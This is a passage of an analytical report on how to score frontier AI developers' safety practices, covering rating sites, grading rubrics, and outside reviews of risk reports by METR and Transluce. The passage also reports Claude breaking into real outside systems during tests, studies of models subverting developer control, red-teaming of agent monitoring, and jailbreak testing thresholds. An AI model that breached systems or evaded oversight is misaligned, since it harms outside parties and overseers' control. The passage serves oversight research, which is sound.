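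Another reader called it silly to give scores based on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The question is fair, because Google DeepMind's 20% depends on how much Stein-Perlman thinks planning matters compared with, say, sharing information about risks, and another expert could reasonably choose different weights. But he was probably right to keep the numbers, since few people would read dozens of pages of notes on seven companies without a guide to where they differ.

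The site's bigger weakness was that it depended on one person's time. Stein-Perlman stopped updating it in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect models released since then or Anthropic's later decision to drop its pause commitment. Developers can no longer raise their scores there. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's list of safety research, but has to add newer papers and missing companies itself.

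### Checking whether the evidence supports the claim

Stein-Perlman's other project, AI Safety Claims, examines whether the evaluations a company publishes support the conclusions it draws from them, which is closer to reviewing a scientific paper than to awarding points.

Suppose a developer says that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and cites the model's score of 55% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A rubric that counts tests would give it credit. Someone checking the argument would ask how human experts do on the same test. If they average 40%, the result is alarming, and the developer needs to explain how the score supports its conclusion. The test may leave out hands-on skills that novices lack. In that case the developer should say so, and say what result would have changed its mind.

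Such gaps are common. A reviewer in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) said the reasoning linking an evaluation to the risk is "usually absent". For example, OpenAI later defended its GPT-5.3-Codex release by relying on an exemption that it had no robust way to test for. A checklist might still credit OpenAI for having the rule and discussing it in a safety report.

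A developer can respond to this kind of criticism by improving its argument without improving its safeguards. A clearer argument at least gives critics something specific to attack, which makes this less worrying. An easier response is to claim less. A company that publishes no evaluations makes no unsupported claims about them, so a reviewer who looks only at published arguments may judge Anthropic or OpenAI more harshly than DeepSeek.

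The method also takes a lot of expert time for every new model, and it produces criticisms that are hard to turn into a ranking. AI Safety Claims has had no updates since September 1, 2025, while the leading developers have released new models every few months.

### The Berkeley assessment

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026 against a list of recommended "high-priority practices" for general-purpose AI. The researchers found that the companies followed the practices to varying degrees, and called for stronger documentation and controls in areas including risk assessment and the management of models after release.

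The practices probably come from Berkeley's own *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). A developer could improve its documentation by describing its current monitoring more fully, but to strengthen its controls it would have to change the monitoring. An assessment that combined documentation and controls in one measure would reward a developer for taking the easier step of adding description.

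### The cheapest way to gain points

These designs differ in what a developer could do to look better without becoming safer:

| Design | Cheapest way to look better | How easy it is |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, 2024 | Write up old work and leave out what went badly | Easy for a company with many researchers |
| Future of Life Institute | Answer the survey and publish existing policies | Easy, but the gains are small |
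| AI Lab Watch | Publish more safety research | Fairly hard while the site was active |
| AI Safety Claims | Make fewer claims or choose easier tests | Easy for a company willing to say little |
| Berkeley assessment | Document existing practices more fully | Probably easy |

Several of these tactics have side benefits. Outsiders can check a survey answer or a newly published policy, and safety research can help other companies. Choosing an easier test has no such benefit and may mislead the developer's own managers about what their model can do.

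A scorer could make selective disclosure less rewarding by announcing a short list of questions before each major release, such as which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, how hard it tried to elicit them, who else checked, and what result would have stopped the release. The scorer would give no credit for unanswered questions and would examine the reasoning behind any answers the way AI Safety Claims does. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so a small paid team could probably keep this up, although one volunteer could not. The scorer still wouldn't catch a developer that gave plausible but false answers. Somebody would have to see the original test records to do that, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes for independent assessors.

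## Can reviewers with inside access score implementation and decisions?

A reviewer with inside access to a developer can read its test logs, interview its staff and see the memo approving a release. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give outside reviewers such access, on quite different terms. These reviewers mostly publish findings rather than grades, but a rubric that could be used to grade those findings has existed since 2024.

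### Seven criteria, three of them about the company

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung) proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators. Graders grade a framework from A to F on each criterion.

| Category | Criterion | What graders look at |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether evidence and experts support the claim that the framework would keep risk acceptable |
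| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the promises are to keep, and whether the developer has the skills and money |
| Adherence | Compliance | Who is responsible, what rewards or penalties staff face, and who monitors them |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the responsible staff have enough resources and protection from, say, the product team |
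| Assurance | Transparency | Whether the commitments are clear, complete and explained |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether outsiders review the framework and audit how the developer carries it out |

Adding a clause does little by itself to raise a developer's grade for adherence. A developer can write that its safety staff are autonomous, but a grader assessing empowerment would want to know how often the product team had overruled them. Adding a promise can even lower the grade for feasibility if the developer lacks the people to keep it. A high grade for credibility is also hard to get, because graders don't judge it by current best practice, so a framework that copied the best text from every competitor could still get a poor grade.

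Developers can still raise their scores somewhat by adding text to their frameworks. The transparency score depends mostly on the text, naming an owner helps the compliance score, and "explicit commitments" to outside review count toward external scrutiny under its description.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, each grade alone. In a Delphi study, experts grade, read each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them and grade again, though they may defer to the best-known participant. In an audit, graders see confidential documents, interview key staff and may watch safety tests. An audit suits the adherence criteria best, since an outside expert could only guess whether a safety team has enough money.

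The only grades in the paper are for five invented frameworks, and nobody appears to have published grades for real ones since. The Future of Life Institute's panel also gives letter grades, but bases them on its own indicators.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would deserve no praise even if it got an A for everything else. For graders who want a total, they suggest multiplying the three category scores instead of adding them. Suppose one framework scores 0.1 for effectiveness and 0.9 for both adherence and assurance, while another scores 0.6 for all three. The first has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.60, but the lower product, 0.08 against 0.22. Multiplication therefore makes it harder for a developer to offset an ineffective framework with high scores in the other two categories. The suggested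 formula also gives each category a weight, but the weights don't affect the ranking because they multiply every developer's total by the same amount. To make effectiveness count more, a scorer would have to raise its score to a higher power, for example by squaring it.

### Procedure, safeguards and decisions

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for a narrower kind of review, in which an independent party assesses whether a developer complies with its own framework. Anthropic and G42 have promised such reviews. The paper distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its implementation can control the risks.

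For scoring, it helps to divide adequacy further, because a company can have good safeguards and still make a bad decision. Take a developer that has promised independent testing before each release. A reviewer could investigate three questions:

- **Did the developer follow its procedure?** Contracts, dates and the testers' report would show whether the testing took place.
- **Did the safeguard work?** The reviewer would need to attack the model's protections, or examine the logs of people who had.
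- **Was the decision sound?** The reviewer would compare what the testers found with the reasons the developer gave for releasing the model.

A review that checks only whether developers followed their own procedures has much of the same problem as presence scoring, and it is more expensive. Suppose one developer has 10 easy requirements and meets them all, while a competitor has 40 demanding ones and misses two. The first would score 100% for compliance and the second 95%. Such a review may take experts several weeks and require access to confidential records. Readers would learn whether the promised tests took place, which is useful, but not whether the tests were any good.

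*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes a safeguard failure that Anthropic disclosed in its own report that month on the dangers from its models. One of the company's classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, the risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose, though no higher than "low". A reviewer who checked only that Anthropic had a classifier and that the right people had approved it might have found nothing wrong during those eleven months.

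Testing the safeguard directly can reveal much more. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Right conclusion, weak argument

METR has done most of the published outside reviews of risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed with that conclusion. Anthropic had given METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the company was withholding from the public.

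In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published its reviews of both versions. Publishing both reviews is a good practice for scorers to copy, because otherwise a developer could submit a weak argument, let the reviewer fix it and take credit for the result.

Two months later, METR (2026) published a more critical review, covering Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noted previous research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no" and, in its argument, overlooked the possibility that AI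 could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A scorer who checked only the conclusion would have given Anthropic full marks. The argument should be scored separately, because a company that reaches the right conclusion from inadequate evidence could reach the wrong one about its next model.

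The reviews of the August report followed a similar pattern. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light review for METR, based only on the internal version of the report. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

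METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The dispute was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public and private accounts. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

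A compliance reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic assessed the threshold and published the result, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much doubt the public sentence left out. That doubt matters more than the exact figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its later assessment of Anthropic's overall rate of progress, estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With uncertainty that wide, an estimate of 1.97 is no real evidence that the true value is below 2. An early-warning threshold is also not much use if a company waits until it is sure it has crossed it.

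METR has also reviewed several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. A scorecard based on inside access would need this kind of joint assessment, because reviews of different companies on different subjects can't produce a fair ranking.

### What reviewers see and what they can publish

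These reviewers had very different levels of access. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research, relying mainly on information that Anthropic supplied. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave access to far more of its internal data. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and sets out the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

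| Review | What reviewers see | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten working days with the model | Anthropic could review and edit the summary |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR on research acceleration | Training, computing and benchmark data, forecasts and staff interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
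| Transluce on OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts, over six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

A grade from any of these reviews would mean little without the terms of the review. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels to describe those terms. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. A scorecard could print the level beside each grade, so that readers could tell a B based on ten days of testing from one based on six months inside the company.

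Developers may also grant less access than they promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the programme OpenAI announced in November 2026 appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one participant, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research, another participant, is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developer's control. Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to reach a definite answer, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports.

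The reviewers did at least secure the right to describe such limits. Transluce will list what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A scorer could use that list to give no marks where a developer withheld the evidence. Otherwise, a developer could easily protect its grade by refusing access to a weak area.

### Scoring one release decision

Suppose a developer's framework forbids it to release a model until specialist testers have searched for 500 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. After 300 hours they have found none. A competitor then launches a similar model, and the developer's chief executive approves the release. The head of safeguards objects in writing and requests the other 200 hours. The framework allows exceptions as long as the developer records a reason, and the developer records one.

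A reviewer who checked only procedure would pass this decision, because the developer ran tests and documented its exception. A reviewer who scored the decision itself might give each part up to four marks:

| Part of the decision | What the records show | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the time | Skilled testers with good access found nothing in 300 hours | 3 |
| Threshold applied | The framework required 500 hours | 1 |
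| Dissent | The objection reached the chief executive, who didn't answer it | 2 |
| Reason for the exception | A competitor's launch | 0 |
| What would have changed the outcome | The approval memo says that a universal jailbreak would have stopped the release, but sets no date for finishing the tests | 2 |

The total is 8 out of 20. The competitor's launch earns no points because it has no bearing on whether the safeguards work. If the missing 200 hours had been meant for testing an image feature that the developer removed before release, the exception could have earned full marks and the threshold three or four points.

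The reviewer can also estimate how much risk the shortcut added. Suppose the model has a universal jailbreak that such testers would take 200 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in each hour. They would miss it 22% of the time in 300 hours and 8% of the time in 500, so stopping early almost triples the chance of releasing the model with the jailbreak undiscovered. If the jailbreak would take 5,000 hours to find, the testers would probably miss it either way, and the reviewer should criticise the framework's threshold more than the exception.

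The last row of the table is the hardest to assess from a single case, because any company can write that a bad result would have stopped a release. A reviewer with access to several years of records could check whether a bad result ever stopped one.

The scoring sheet deliberately leaves out what happened after the release. Suppose a careful release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to serious harm and a reckless one has a 1 in 50 chance. A reviewer who thinks a release is equally likely to be either, and then sees no harm, should lower the probability of recklessness only from 50% to 49.5%. After ten harmless releases, either all careful or all reckless, the probability is still 45%, so a developer's clean record is almost no evidence that it was careful. Serious harm after a single release would raise the probability from 50% to 95%, but 98 out of 100 reckless releases would cause no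 such harm, and a reviewer who waited for it would miss them.

Common outcomes are more useful. Before each release, the developer could write down how likely it thinks it is that outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within a month. If it put the chance at 5% each time and outsiders succeeded after six of its next ten releases, a reviewer would have good reason to distrust its judgement.

### Confidential evidence

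Companies have real secrets to protect. Anthropic said its redactions in the acceleration assessment were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster, which would be a safety problem as well as a commercial one. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

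Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks reviewers should aim for more than a trusted verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should produce and publish new evidence. Competitors could then copy methods that work, other scientists could judge whether the investigators were any good, and developers would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly reviewer. Her argument is a serious objection to secret scoring, because other experts can't check a developer's B+ if the reviewer can't show the reasons for it.

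Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body can compare the evidence with the public report. A government regulator would be a better recipient, because the committee belongs to the organisation under review.

Reviewers can also leak or lose what they learn. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May other attackers tried to access its internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses (METR, 2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). A developer can reasonably insist that reviewers work on its premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do.

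### Money, friends and the power to leave

Reviewers who depend on a developer's fees have a reason to judge it leniently. METR did its Mythos 5.1 evaluation unpaid, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company.

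Refusing fees doesn't make a reviewer independent, however. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

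This criticism seems right about authority but too dismissive of the reviews. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company might have crossed a threshold, and a captured reviewer would have had reason to keep quiet about both. Still, METR has agreed each time that the risk was low. That may be because the risk really was low, or because a reviewer that wants to keep its access finds that conclusion easier to publish, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

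Reviewers would be more independent if developers paid into a common fund and a regulator used it to appoint reviewers for fixed terms. OpenAI, which now has the right to approve each member of Transluce's team, could then only raise security concerns. *Frontier AI Auditing* also examines the risks of having the audited company pay, and the alternatives.

### Too few reviewers

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that few people have the expertise to grade criteria such as credibility. One group, METR, has reviewed Anthropic's reports, tested its models and placed six employees inside the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR is also one of the four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. If METR consistently misses something, scores for several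 developers could be wrong in the same way.

Scorers can save experts' time by reviewing a few decisions instead of all of them. Each year, two experts could examine one release from each leading developer, chosen at random after the fact so that staff wouldn't know in advance which records would be reviewed. The experts should score the release separately before comparing notes. If one gave our imaginary release 8 out of 20 and the other gave it 15, the scorecard shouldn't rank companies on a difference of three points.

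Accountants and safety engineers from other industries could handle the procedural checks, while AI specialists judge the evidence and safeguards. Anthropic has already engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

### Records written for the reviewer

Once a developer knows that reviewers give marks for dissent and careful reasoning, its staff may start writing memos with the reviewers in mind. A manager could invite a mild objection, answer it at length and file both. Serious arguments would move to phone calls. The score would then go up while the record became less honest. This could be worse than having no score, because companies need frank internal records to learn from their mistakes.

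Reviewers can reduce the problem by relying on records that staff create for other reasons, as nursing home ratings did with payroll records. For AI developers, these records include test logs, the history of changes to a model's safeguards, and messages sent before the decision to release. Reviewers can also interview the people who objected. Months of logs that agree with a memo and with several people's memories are much harder to fake than the memo alone. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors provide for discussions with employees.

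A company can also discover incidents it had missed when it gathers raw records for a reviewer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a fourth case in a set that its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If METR had accepted a written summary of the first search, Anthropic might never have found the fourth case.
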